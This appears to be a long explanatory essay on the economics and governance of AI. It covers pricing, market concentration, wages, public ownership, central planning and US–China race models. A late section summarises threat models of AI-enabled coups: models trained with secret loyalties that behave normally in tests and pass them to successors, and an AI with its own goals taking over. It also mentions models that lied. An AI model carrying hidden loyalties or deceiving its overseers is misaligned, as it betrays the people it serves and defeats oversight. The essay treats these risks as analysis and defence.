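If training the model also costs 20, a developer that charges 2 per unit loses the full 20 however many units it sells, because the price only covers the cost of running each unit. Charging more wouldn't recover the training cost in this market, since even a single seller makes only 16 above its running costs. The model is still worth building, because at a price of 2 users would gain 32, which is 12 more than the training cost.

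With twice as many identical users, a single seller could make 32, enough to pay for one training run, but two developers would need 40 between them to pay for two. In the original market, three rivals who each trained a model would spend 60 to create a surplus of 30. However, three developers trying to outdo each other may build better models than one would, and the example doesn't account for this.

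Open weights allow competition without repeating the training. One developer spends 20 and publishes the model, any hosting company can run it, and the price falls to 2. Someone still has to cover the 20, which could be a company with other profitable businesses, such as Alibaba, or a government that pays for the compute. Public funding is easiest to justify when, as here, a model is worth more than it costs but no seller can recover that cost. But the government must judge the model's value in advance, and developers applying for the money have an incentive to exaggerate it.

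Developers seem to pass on some of their training costs to customers. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), a study of prices for AI model services, estimates that a 1 per cent higher training cost goes with a 0.43 per cent higher price. At that rate, a model that cost twice as much to train sells for about 35 per cent more. Customers may be paying part of that difference for quality, since expensive models also tend to be better.

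Established companies also have a cost advantage over newcomers. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) separates full cost, which includes the price of the hardware, from marginal cost, which doesn't. If the running cost is 2 per unit and chips add 1, a company that has already paid for its chips can sell at 2.50 and still make money on each unit, while a newcomer needs 3 to cover its full cost. Established companies can therefore compete hard with each other and still keep newcomers out, at least until newer chips become so cheap to run that they cancel the advantage.

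The same analysis describes two ways prices for the best models could develop. Under "sticky pricing", contracts and the trouble of switching keep these prices high while ordinary models get cheaper. Under "coupled pricing", customers' software sends each request to the cheapest adequate model, and premium prices fall roughly in proportion to ordinary ones. The wide price gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and MiniMax's M4 is compatible with both accounts, since coupled pricing would preserve the ratio between their prices. Telling the accounts apart would require tracking prices over time.

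### Who keeps the gains

Competition gives users the whole gain in the table because developers can always run more copies of the model. If there are only enough chips for 4 units, users will pay 6 for the fourth unit, and developers bid against each other for chips until the rent equals the entire margin of 4 per unit. The chip owner collects 16 and users keep 8, the same as under a single seller, even though the market for AI is fully competitive. Users would then gain from another chip factory, a new power station or a public data centre, but not from breaking up a developer. Owners of land with a grid connection, or of data that nobody else has, can collect the same kind of rent.

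The gain can also go to companies that build products on top of the models. In the essay *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the Oxford economist Carvalho (2025) compares AI with the internet boom of the late 1990s. Investors expected infrastructure suppliers such as Cisco to make large profits, but Google, Facebook and Amazon made them instead. If frontier models become interchangeable, large providers of AI applications could profit in the same way, and they could grow faster than earlier companies did by using AI agents in place of staff.

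Use of a model may also strengthen its developer, because customers' requests and ratings provide data for the next version. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) models this loop and finds that the market becomes a natural monopoly once feedback improves quality fast enough relative to the rate at which old data lose value. The paper argues that training on human ratings and AI-generated data pushes the industry past this threshold, and it recommends a tax on data or mandatory data sharing.

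So far, however, the market has become less concentrated. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* puts the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, calculated from shares in per cent, at 4,558 in early 2023. Three years later it was 54 per cent lower, at about 2,090. This is equivalent to going from 2.2 equal-sized suppliers to 4.8. OpenAI's share fell from 65 to 34 per cent, while DeepSeek's rose from zero to 13 per cent within 18 months. Developers were training on human ratings throughout this period, so the feedback was either too weak to tip the market or has not had enough time to do so.

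Even so, the market is still far from competitive. It remains highly concentrated by the threshold of 1,800 that the American authorities adopted in 2023, although *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* describes it as having moved from highly to moderately concentrated. The four largest suppliers held 81 per cent. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) also reported a continuing consensus that concentration was high, and signs that other organisations were becoming more dependent on the large AI companies.

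Competition authorities could block mergers, or require developers to share data or publish models. A developer that must publish its models may invest less or change its prices. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) finds that openness mandates lower total welfare under some conditions, so the case for a mandate depends on how developers respond. Data sharing makes most sense if the feedback loop turns out to be strong.

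Carvalho thinks market shares are too narrow a measure and wants regulators to look at how much of the whole economy one owner controls. In his example, someone buys 51 per cent of a company worth $100 billion, which then buys 51 per cent of ten companies worth $10 billion each. Each of those buys 51 per cent of ten companies worth $1 billion each. The person now controls companies worth $300 billion but has a right to only about 30 per cent of their profits. If the companies are in different industries, the index for each market may not change at all.

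### Wages and ownership

Cheap AI makes people better off as buyers but can make them worse off as workers. If AI can do an hour of a bookkeeper's work for $5, an employer who is indifferent between the two won't pay a person more than $5 for that hour. If a single developer charged $20 for the same service, the bookkeeper could earn up to $20. Competition between developers is good for users, but it therefore lowers the wages of people whose work AI can fully replace. Using the AI herself doesn't help the bookkeeper much, because her clients have the same access and no longer need her.

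The result changes if AI can do only nine of the ten steps in her job. She can then serve many more clients, and the step that still needs a person becomes the bottleneck. Her pay may rise or fall, depending on how much more bookkeeping clients want when it gets cheaper. In a related pattern that economists call Baumol's cost disease, slow tasks take up a growing share of spending as others become very productive. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (Nayebi, 2025) builds this into a model of the whole economy, in which care, oversight and judgement stay valuable because other work cannot easily replace them.

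How long that protection lasts is disputed. Carvalho argues that earlier machines replaced mostly physical work, and people moved into jobs that required thinking. If AI takes over thinking as well, people may have no more advanced work to move into. He acknowledges that every previous round of automation created new tasks and none ended in mass unemployment. But AGI, as defined here, could do the new intellectual tasks too, which would leave people with physical work and work that customers want a human to do.

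Access to AI determines what people pay for it, but whether they receive any income when it replaces them depends on who owns it. Even with good access, a household that saves $2,000 a year through cheaper services and loses $10,000 in wages is $8,000 worse off. To break even, it would need $8,000 a year from shares in the companies that own the machines, or from a public fund or tax that shared out their profits.

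Nayebi calculates how capable AI would have to become before a government could finance a payment to everyone worth 11 per cent of GDP. He uses this figure as a yardstick because it is about the size of a universal basic income. The central condition is simple:

AI income as a share of GDP × share captured by the public × (1 − operating costs) ≥ 0.11

The public can capture a share of AI income through taxes or ownership. Suppose it uses that share to fund a payment of about 11 per cent of GDP. Ignoring operating costs, which are treated here as a share of AI income, that income must reach 73 per cent of GDP if the public captures 15 per cent of it, or a third of GDP if the public captures 33 per cent. In Nayebi's model, raising the public share from today's level of roughly 15 per cent to 33 per cent lowers the required productivity of AI on automated tasks from 5.6 times its pre-AI level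 to 3.2 times. His formula implies that full public ownership would lower it only to about 1.5 times, so going from 15 to 33 per cent reduces the requirement more than going from 33 to 100 per cent. A smaller payment of 5 per cent of GDP would require 3.3 times the pre-AI level at today's share and 1.9 times at 33 per cent.

The exact thresholds are uncertain because they depend on Nayebi's assumption that better AI increases the weight of automated tasks in the economy. If better AI instead worked like additional machinery, the owners' share of GDP would shrink under the same equations as AI improved, because the scarce human tasks would become more valuable. The effect of public capture doesn't depend on this assumption, since a government that collects twice the share of any given income has twice as much to distribute.

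Nayebi also points out that competition policy can reduce the money available to share. In the pricing example, a 33 per cent tax on the single seller's profit raises 5.3. Added to the users' surplus of 8, that makes 13.3, much less than the 32 users get under competition. Users are therefore worse off if a government protects a monopoly in order to tax it. A displaced worker who buys little AI may be better off, because she gains almost nothing from a lower price and could receive a payment from the tax. A government could avoid choosing between lower prices and tax revenue by allowing competition between developers and taxing what stays scarce, such as chip profits or land.

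Singapore and Abu Dhabi use another method, in which the state owns assets and receives the returns directly. This works even where companies are good at avoiding tax. But a state that owns part of a dominant developer also profits from the developer's high prices, so it may be less willing to let in competitors.

### Local knowledge and central decisions

In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that no central planner could run an economy well, because the necessary knowledge is scattered among millions of people. A shipper knows which vehicles are travelling half empty, and a shopkeeper knows what the regular customers like. They couldn't pass all of this on in time for a planner to use it, but in a market they don't need to, because each can act on what they know and respond to prices. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI weakens this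 case for decentralised decisions. It can turn knowledge once kept in people's heads into data that others can own, and it can process far more data than the people in a head office could.

Their model has a headquarters and two local managers, who might run two cafés in a chain. Whoever owns the ovens has something to fall back on if the partners fall out, and so has a stronger reason to put effort into the business. Let λ be the factor by which extra effort becomes more valuable when headquarters directs both cafés together. Let α be the share of the value of her extra effort that a manager could still realise without headquarters. Central ownership is then certain to create more value if

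λ > 1 + 3α

If α is 0.2, coordination has to make effort more than 1.6 times as valuable. But coordination brings no such advantage as long as only the manager knows her neighbourhood. Headquarters can't make good use of an oven without her knowledge, so taking the oven away weakens her motivation without adding to headquarters' motivation. This is Hayek's conclusion in the model's terms. Once AI has captured her knowledge in sales records and customer data, headquarters can own both the oven and the knowledge, and the 1.6 threshold then applies.

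For a chain of N cafés whose headquarters can keep track of only K, the condition becomes

λ > (N / K) × (1 + α(N + 1) / (N − 1))

With 100 cafés and α still at 0.2, λ must exceed about 6 if headquarters can follow 20 of them, but only 1.2 if it can follow all 100. Both formulas are sufficient conditions, so central ownership may be better even when they are not met. They also make strong simplifying assumptions, including that every café gains equally from coordination.

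The early evidence comes mostly from retail. In the 1980s, a computer system at Mrs. Fields Cookies instructed each branch when to bake and when to hand out free samples. Walmart linked its stores by satellite and moved decisions about stock to its head office. Retailers with fewer than 100 employees took more than half of American retail spending in 1982 and about a quarter by 2017. This evidence fits the theory but is a weak test of it, because cheaper imports and takeover financing also helped the chains, and nearly all of this happened before generative AI.

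Knowledge can also move outwards from headquarters. Goldfarb replies in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization* that much of what a franchise knows about marketing and supply chains sits at headquarters, while the local work already follows a manual. An independent restaurant with good AI could forecast its own demand and manage its stock without joining a chain. Platforms such as Shopify already coordinate many small sellers who make their own decisions. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that knowledge can move outwards, but expect central control to win where the branches depend heavily on each other.

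Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* makes the more basic objection that some knowledge doesn't exist until someone tries something in a market. Sony's surveys found no demand for a tape player that couldn't record, but the company launched the Walkman in 1979 anyway. People came to want it partly because it existed, so no amount of earlier data would have revealed the demand. The essay also argues that recordings probably can't capture everything a bank manager senses when a client asks for more time to repay a loan. This argument is weaker because, as the essay acknowledges, self-driving cars already use a skill that people once thought impossible to put into words.

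The Walkman argument is a strong objection to a single plan for the whole economy, but it barely applies to a café chain that competes with other chains. The model describes the inside of one firm, and a firm with a powerful headquarters still has to respond to prices and can still fail. The model does not include competitors, so it cannot show that removing them would do no harm, which a case for a planned economy would have to show. The more realistic prospect is an economy with fewer and larger firms, where local managers have less discretion and therefore less reason to develop their skills.

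Centralisation of this kind doesn't require centralised AI development. Any headquarters can buy AI from one of ten developers, or download it, and use it to take decisions away from its branches. Having few AI developers also doesn't guarantee that information stays dispersed among other firms. In *Would AI enabled communism work*, a Khaleej Times column, the economist Daron Acemoglu points out that the leading AI companies' own business is centralising information. He was referring to Google and Microsoft, and the field has widened since, but a handful of companies still receive requests from a large part of the world's businesses.

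### Countries without a frontier developer

A country that imports all its AI can lose tax revenue as well as control. Automation reduces its revenue from taxes on wages, and the profits go to foreign companies. Carvalho describes how such a company could keep its intellectual property in a tax haven and charge its local subsidiary for using it. If the subsidiary earned 100 and paid 95 in fees, the country could tax only the remaining 5. A tax on consumption would be harder to avoid, but it takes a larger share of income from the poor and raises little if many people are out of work.

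Dependence also weakens a country's position in negotiations, since the developer or its government could threaten to withdraw the service. The strength of that threat depends on how much better the newest model is than the best one the country could run itself. When open models are about half a year behind, a country with its own data centres has a good fallback for most work, though perhaps not for defence against the newest cyberattacks.

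Carvalho recommends that democratic countries other than the United States build "sovereign" AI, which they own and control. Denmark has built a supercomputer called Gefion to do this, and Japan, France and Canada have similar projects. The owners decide who may use these machines, but many of them, including Gefion, use Nvidia chips, so their owners still need an American supplier for the next generation. Public compute of this kind therefore protects existing services better than future ones. Some countries without a frontier developer have bargaining power through the chip supply chain. The only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips is in the Netherlands, and according to Carvalho one company in Taiwan makes 92 per cent of the world's advanced processors.

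Poorer countries have fewer such options, and proposals for international benefit sharing mainly concern them. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) defines benefit sharing as efforts to support and speed up international access to AI's economic or wider benefits. It identifies three motives: helping poorer countries grow, letting them shape the technology, and serving the foreign policy of the leading states. An American official who wants other countries to buy American rather than Chinese AI may therefore support the same programme, for a while, as a development agency that wants to reduce poverty.

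What a programme shares should depend on its motive. Cheap access to models can help a clinic or a school quickly, but it leaves the country dependent. Sharing compute, data and training for engineers could give the country its own developers, though it also risks spreading dangerous capabilities and slowing progress at the frontier. Money gives the recipient the most flexibility, but it is hard to get from companies and governments, and it gives the country no say in how AI develops. In their summary of the report, Clare, Manning and Dennis expect that a full scheme would need a combination of these.

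Sellers have a reason to offer some access on their own. Suppose the single seller from the pricing example, which charges 6, also faces a poorer country with demand P = 4 − Q. Nobody there buys at 6. At a separate price of 3, users there buy one unit and gain 0.5, and the seller makes an extra 1 in profit. Regional prices benefit both sides as long as buyers can't resell the service to richer countries.

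One of the five obstacles that Clare and colleagues discuss is that falling prices and open models may make a formal programme unnecessary for ordinary services. They note that users in more than 150 countries have downloaded open models hundreds of millions of times. But a downloaded model is of little use without reliable electricity and internet access, so public money would probably do more good spent on those than on subsidising model access. The other obstacles are that companies and states may refuse to share, sharing may spread dangerous capabilities, rivalry between the leading states may limit it, and a donor may use it to pressure the recipient. Dennis and colleagues observe that this leverage is a drawback for countries seeking independence but may appeal to the donor.

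### Evidence from the market and from work

Companies' revenue is a poor guide to how much the public gains. Anthropic's large revenue shows that customers value its models. In the pricing example, though, the single seller takes in 24, while competing sellers together take in 16 and leave users with four times as much surplus as the single seller does. If open models pushed prices down, the industry's revenue could fall while its usefulness increased. Open models are already far cheaper on the easier cyber tasks that the AI Security Institute tested, but this is weak evidence about the harder tasks for which customers pay premium prices.

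AI has also spread quickly among users. Goldfarb cites a survey by Bick, Blandin and Deming which found that 40 per cent of American adults aged 18 to 64 were using generative AI by late 2024, a faster uptake than for computers or the internet. The survey counted people, so it doesn't measure how many firms had reorganised their work. Wide use of a technology doesn't guarantee lasting productivity growth. By 2000 more than 90 per cent of large American workplaces used the internet for basic services, but Carvalho reports that labour productivity growth has since fallen by 62 per cent from its 1995 to 2005 pace.

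Most evidence about AI's effect on work concerns AI that assists people. In an experiment that Dell'Acqua and colleagues published in 2025, individuals with AI did as well in an innovation challenge as teams without it. This is good news for someone starting a business, but an employer might conclude that it needs fewer people. The experiment measured performance on a task, so it couldn't show whether AI would lead to more new businesses or fewer jobs. Nayebi interprets the research as showing that many AI systems in use still help workers more than they replace them.

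If companies hire fewer junior programmers, the cause may be AI, but it may also be high interest rates or too much hiring a few years earlier. A convincing study of AI's effect on employment would compare jobs that are more and less exposed to AI within the same companies. It would also follow the people who were not hired, since some may find other work.

None of this can be extrapolated to AGI. As long as AI does nine steps out of ten, each improvement can make the person who does the tenth more valuable. Once AI can do the tenth too, that person competes directly with it. Wages in exposed jobs could therefore rise for years and then fall suddenly, and a fall in wages today would not prove that AGI is close.

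### A path to extreme concentration

Carvalho's essay examines what could happen if AI reached that point. He calls the outcome a tail risk, meaning unlikely but very harmful, and gives no probability. In his scenario, the best AI still requires huge investment and secret methods. Governments want growth and fear falling behind rivals, so they exempt the leading companies from ordinary rules, help finance them and guard their secrets. State backing lets the companies borrow cheaply and buy up energy suppliers, chip makers and firms that use AI, until a large part of the world economy is inside what he calls an "AI black hole".

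The scenario depends on a lasting lead, and the short leads and lags seen up to late 2026 are little evidence for one. Carvalho also considers a case without such a lead, and thought this case had become more likely after DeepSeek released R1. State involvement is more plausible, given the American controls on chips and overseas data centres. But state support for an industry can preserve several competitors as well as one, and restrictions on a foreign rival do not merge domestic companies.

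The black hole also grows through what economists call hold-up. A firm dismisses its accountants, rebuilds its work around AI and then faces a much higher price. It can't easily rehire, so how much it pays depends on the other models available. If the best model is worth 100 to the firm and an older open model is worth 85, the supplier can charge at most 15 more than the older one costs to run. If two suppliers offer equally good models, they can charge even less unless they act together, which Carvalho's argument requires. Authorities can make hold-up harder by prosecuting collusion and requiring suppliers to let customers move their data and software elsewhere. Both measures are most useful before firms become dependent.

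Carvalho also argues that human ability could collapse. When Google DeepMind's system AlphaCode went from beating half of the participants in coding competitions to beating 85 per cent, students had less reason to learn to code. If fewer students learn, the next system outperforms an even larger share of people, weakening the incentive again. The mechanism is plausible, but Carvalho supports it with historical analogies and general research on learning, and doesn't measure how strong the loop is. He also mentions a counterexample from the board game Go, where players studied the AI systems that beat them and one player later defeated a top program by exploiting its weaknesses.

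Carvalho's most serious argument applies even without a monopoly in AI. Factory owners once needed healthy, educated workers and had to worry about strikes. With AGI and capable robots, they would need neither workers nor customers. In his example, a family that owns a car factory converts it to make household robots, which then grow the family's food and do its cleaning. The family sells nothing and pays no wages, so there are no transactions to tax. Measured GDP could fall even while the family lives in luxury, which is partly why he predicts that GDP might shrink in an age of abundant machines.

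This last step assumes that robots can do nearly all physical work, including mining, repairs and security, and that wealthy families would give up the variety that trade provides. A government could also tax the land, the robots or the factory itself, which are harder to hide than income. The greater weakness of such taxes is that they might never pass if the owners' wealth also gave them control of the government. Carvalho expects the owners to stop supporting public education, pensions and a basic income once they no longer depend on workers. Pensioners are a partial counterexample, since they receive large transfers without working, but they vote in countries whose governments still rely on taxing other people's work.

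While wages are still high, workers have the votes and bargaining power to demand shares in a public fund that owns part of the AI industry. If they wait until AI has replaced them, they will be asking for a transfer from people who no longer need anything from them. But an early fund might buy into the wrong companies, and it would spend money that could go to present needs. A fund that also held chip makers, energy companies and land would lose less if profits went to someone other than AI developers.

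## Governing AI when a few actors control it

People who want to centralise AI development usually argue that a few developers are easier to supervise than many, have less reason to race, and can better protect their models from theft. Each claim is partly true. But centralising also removes people and organisations that could stop the remaining developers from abusing their position, so its supporters have to show that the gain in control is worth the loss of outside checks.

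Much of the debate concerns the United States. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares a single project with several. It is a research note by Davidson and Hadshar, published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of very advanced AI. They treat "Western" as mostly American because they see no plausible AGI developer outside the United States and China. The note defines centralising as merging all existing AGI projects or shutting down all but the leading one. Either step would require substantial involvement by the US government, which might or might not own the resulting project.

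### Supervising three developers, or one

Easier oversight is a good reason to prefer three AI developers to 30. A regulator with 60 inspectors can send 20 to each of three developers but only two to each of 30. With three, officials can also get everyone who could halt a dangerous training run onto one call.

Easier oversight is a weaker reason to go from three laboratories to one. Inspectors of three laboratories can ask why one skipped a test the other two ran. Rival developers also have the expertise to spot each other's misconduct and an incentive to expose it, as Davidson and Hadshar note. Inspectors of a single project have nothing to compare it with, and may depend on the project's own staff to explain what they are looking at.

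Developers also become harder to punish as their number falls. If a regulator suspends one of three developers, that developer's customers can move to the other two. Suspending the only developer would leave hospitals, banks and the army without a service they may rely on, so a threat to do it is not very credible. If the government owns the project, the ministers who should supervise it will also want credit for its progress.

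### A race between developers

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a formal version of the claim that fewer developers race less. It assumes that n teams compete to build the first AI and that this AI will be very powerful. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

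A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At an enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster, while at 0 it doesn't mind who wins.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more to the team than losing to a rival, so the expected gain is εse/μ. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases the cut only makes its AI more dangerous, which costs ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

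s = μ / (e × n)

If this is more than 1, every team chooses complete safety. When μ and e are both 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, which makes the probability of disaster 50 per cent. Five teams each choose 0.2, which makes it 80 per cent.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these probabilities of disaster, in per cent:

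| What each team knows | Two teams, μ = 1, e = 1 | Five teams, μ = 1, e = 1 | Two teams, μ = 5, e = 0.5 | Five teams, μ = 5, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50 | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| Only its own | 67 | 83 | 3 | 1 |
| Everyone's | 67 | 83 | 10 | 22 |

When μ is high, skill matters much more than cutting corners, so the risk falls. In one case, where each team knows only its own capability, five teams are safer than two, because teams take risks when they are weak and the best of five is seldom weak. When everyone's capability is public, the leader is less cautious if its lead is small, and the lead is usually smaller with more teams. Developers in late 2026 are between the lower two rows, since they publish test results but sometimes hold back their best models.

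Enmity between teams can matter as much as the number of teams. With no information and μ at 1, going from five teams to two lowers the risk from 80 to 50 per cent. Halving the enmity as well reduces the risk to zero. Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommend building trust and sharing discoveries as well as merging teams.

The model is too favourable to centralising because it assumes that a monopoly would be careful and competent, which is one of the main things in dispute. In the model, a team without rivals chooses complete safety, since it gains nothing from cutting corners, and complete safety never fails. A real project with no competitors could still be careless if it faced a political deadline or if its managers misjudged the danger.

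The model also assumes that the race ends when the first team wins, so a careful winner makes everyone safe. In late 2026, followers reach a given level of capability within months of the leader and can make their own mistakes. The model therefore understates the danger of having many developers, and with it the case for centralising.

### The race between the United States and China

Merging American developers would leave the rivalry with China in place. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND study (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), models that rivalry as a game in which each country either develops AGI at a baseline pace or accelerates by compromising safety. The first country to build AGI receives A and the other receives B. If only one country accelerates, the other still comes first with probability x, which is below one half. If at least one accelerates,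 both lose c because of the added risk of catastrophe.

Suppose A is 100, B is 40 and x is 0.3. Each country then expects the following payoff:

| | Rival is careful | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Country is careful | 70 | 58 − c |
| Country accelerates | 82 − c | 70 − c |

If c is below 12, accelerating is better whatever the rival does. Both countries accelerate and get 70 − c, although both could have had 70. This is a prisoner's dilemma. If c is above 12, a country does best to be careful as long as its rival is. Mutual caution is then stable, but so is mutual acceleration, and the countries have to trust each other enough to end up with the better result. In general, the game is a prisoner's dilemma if

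(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

The danger, c, does not affect the choice of a country that expects its rival to accelerate. The model assumes that a single accelerating country imposes the whole cost, so c appears in both cells of the right-hand column. Abraham and colleagues list this assumption among those that future work could change. If a second accelerating country added the same amount of risk again, the bottom right cell would be 70 − 2c, and any c above 12 would make a country stay careful even against an accelerating rival. The pessimistic result therefore depends on how much danger a second accelerating country adds to the first, which is a technical question.

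They also consider a race over many rounds, in which AGI fails to arrive in any given round with probability p. A careful country earns C per round in the meantime, and a country that accelerates alone earns F. If both commit to one strategy until AGI arrives, mutual caution is stable when

((1 − p) / p) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c) < C − F

With the numbers above and c at 5, the payoff per round from caution has to exceed the payoff from accelerating by 0.8 if p is 0.9, and by 7 if p is 0.5. Restraint is therefore harder to sustain when AGI seems close. Countries that can react to each other may do better, because each can threaten to accelerate permanently if the other cheats. The threat works only if they can detect cheating, so Abraham and colleagues consider verification essential.

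*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a later RAND paper (Root, 2026), starts from a more hostile situation. Root finds that mutual cooperation would produce the most economic growth, but that both countries end up sabotaging each other. Adding "wonder weapons", repeated play or pre-emptive strikes makes the competition worse. Cooperation becomes possible when the model includes risks that accumulate for both sides, such as misuse or loss of control.

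In both RAND papers, fear of a shared catastrophe favours restraint. Repeated play can support cooperation in one paper but worsens competition in the other. These results depend on assumed payoffs, so they are not forecasts. The models are most useful for showing which beliefs leaders would have to change.

Centralising could change the race by enlarging the American lead. If the United States pooled its compute and got well ahead, it could slow down when the most dangerous systems arrived and still stay ahead. The RAND game gives both countries equal chances at the start, so it can't represent this argument. Forethought gives several reasons why the argument may fail. China could centralise too, and perhaps do so more efficiently. Bureaucracy and a lack of competing ideas could slow an American project. Politicians who had justified the merger by the need to beat China would find it hard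 to order a pause, however large the lead.

China might also respond with force. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) assesses "mutually assured AI malfunction", a proposal under which states would sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash) examines when such rivalry could lead to war. According to a RAND paper quoted in the newsletter Import AI, an attack is most likely if leaders expect explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting advantage for whoever is first. A government that merged its whole industry to reach AGI first would give its rival strong evidence that it held these expectations.

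Some researchers would rather reduce the fear behind the race. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Sarah Kreps makes the less common argument that faster AGI development could make the rivalry more stable.

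### Protecting one project or several

The security argument for centralising is that fewer projects give attackers fewer targets. In an example from the replies to Davidson and Hadshar, an attacker has a 50 per cent chance of stealing the weights from a single project. If there were three independent projects, each equally well protected, the chance of at least one theft would be 1 − 0.5³, or 88 per cent. Even if the attacker had to divide its effort and had only a 33 per cent chance against each project, the chance of at least one theft would be 70 per cent. Each of the three would need to reduce its risk to about 21 per cent to match the single project.

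This calculation assumes that the three attacks are independent and that a theft from any project would do equal harm. One attack may succeed against all laboratories that use the same software, which would bring the combined risk closer to 50 per cent. If one project is well behind the others, its weights are worth less to a thief.

A single project might become a larger target. If the government wanted to win and spent far more, three laboratories with 100 employees each could become one project with 1,000 employees, giving spies more people to bribe or deceive. Foreign intelligence services would have a stronger motive to steal the project's model weights, and might start earlier, before the defences were ready. Forethought concludes that the weights would be harder to steal but a more attractive target. Centralising might therefore keep out criminals and weaker states without doing much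 to stop China.

Davidson and Hadshar reply that security should be judged by whether it is good enough, a standard several projects could all meet. They expect that the US government could protect two to five projects at the second-highest level of a five-level security scale, and possibly at the highest. They acknowledge that neither of them is a security expert. If several projects could not meet the standard, the case for merging them would be much stronger. Protection against theft also does not restrict the orders a project's own leaders can give.

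### How AI could replace the people rulers depend on

Rulers need other people to carry out their orders. A president who wants to ignore an election result needs soldiers to guard buildings, officials to run ministries and engineers to keep the power on. Any of them can refuse, delay or tell a journalist.

Suppose an unlawful order fails if any of 200 people refuses, and each has an independent 2 per cent chance of refusing. The order then succeeds about 2 per cent of the time. If AI does most of the work and only ten people are needed, it succeeds 82 per cent of the time. Real chains of command can survive some refusals, and one refusal often encourages others. But the example shows why a ruler gains from replacing even people who would almost certainly have obeyed.

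Forethought's 2025 report on AI-enabled coups describes three ways a small group could use such systems. In the first, the AI is openly loyal to a leader. A government replaces analysts, administrators and eventually soldiers with AI systems that follow the leader's instructions. Each replacement may look like an ordinary efficiency measure, and no law needs to change. Once enough of the state runs on these systems, the leader can order them to do something illegal, and they obey unless their developers trained them to refuse.

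The second way uses a secret loyalty. Someone at a developer trains a model to favour a particular person's interests while behaving normally in tests. The government buys the model for its ministries and armed forces without knowing about the loyalty. If developers then use the model to build its successors, the loyalty could carry over to them, and the person would eventually control systems that belong to others.

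The third is exclusive access, where a few people at a developer, or in the part of government that supervises it, can use a much better model than anyone else has. They use it for planning, persuasion, cyberattacks or weapons design before their opponents have anything comparable. This can happen even if the model has no hidden purpose, as long as it is allowed to help with these tasks.

After the coup, AI also helps the new rulers stay in power. They need fewer people to monitor opponents, run the economy and collect revenue, so a general strike or mass resignation would hurt them less than it would have hurt an earlier dictator. But they may lose power to the AI itself. To seize power with AI, they have to give it control of weapons and infrastructure, and few people would be left to check it. A system with goals of its own could then take over.

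A single project makes several of these steps easier. It has no competitor with similar capabilities, and no commercial pressure to sell its best model instead of keeping it for insiders. Fewer independent experts can look for hidden loyalties, and the project will probably be closer to the government. However, Davidson and Hadshar mention in a footnote that in a fierce race, a chief executive could more easily justify skipping the checks that would catch a secret loyalty.

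Several defences address the problem directly. Developers can train models to refuse clearly illegal orders, whoever gives them, and let outside experts test them for hidden loyalties. Armed forces can buy from more than one supplier. Parliaments and courts can have access to models as capable as the executive's. These measures help most if they are in place before AI does much of the government's work, because AI may replace the people who would have to enforce them later.

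### The verdict against one Western project, and the replies

Forethought sums up the effects of having one project instead of several roughly as follows:

| | Likely effect | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Racing within the West | Less | Regulation might achieve much of the same, and rivals would no longer compete on safety |
| Racing with China | Unclear | How much China speeds up in response |
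| Security | Unclear | Whether better protection outweighs more serious attacks |
| Power | More concentrated | How well the project's designers limit its authority |

The authors call the overall effect of centralising very unclear, but their best guess is that it would be harmful. They expect it to do little to reduce the risk of AI escaping human control, because China would speed up and regulation could curb much of the racing between American companies anyway. They are more confident that centralising would concentrate power further, and they have seen no plan that would reliably stop a powerful project from ignoring its own checks.

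In a long reply to the post, one commenter argues that this underrates the risk of AI takeover. The commenter compares building an AGI to drawing from an urn that contains both safe and dangerous AIs. Each project is another draw, so society should take as few as possible, even if no one is racing. If each project has an independent 5 per cent chance of producing an uncontrollable AI, the chance that at least one does so is 14 per cent with three projects and 26 per cent with six. The commenter also believes that attackers have an advantage over defenders, so a safe AI built three months earlier would provide little protection.

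Davidson and Hadshar answer that more projects mean more attempts to make AI safe. One responsible developer could show how to do it, or produce strong evidence that current methods are dangerous, and either would change how the others behave. They would prefer five projects, two of which have solved the problem, to a single project with a two-in-five chance of having solved it. A safe AI from one project could also help contain a dangerous AI from another. But they concede that fewer projects could be safer once AI can design weapons capable of ending civilisation, because a single bad project would then be enough to end it.

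Sharing a solution would mean giving valuable secrets to competitors, and the commenter saw little sign that companies were willing to do this. In a later exchange, the commenter added that several companies had released models that blatantly lied, and that customers had used them anyway. The respondent accepted this as evidence against competition on safety, but doubted that an ordinary government-led project would do much better, and still preferred two projects to either one or six. This position is more moderate than the post's title suggests, and it fits the argument about supervision well.

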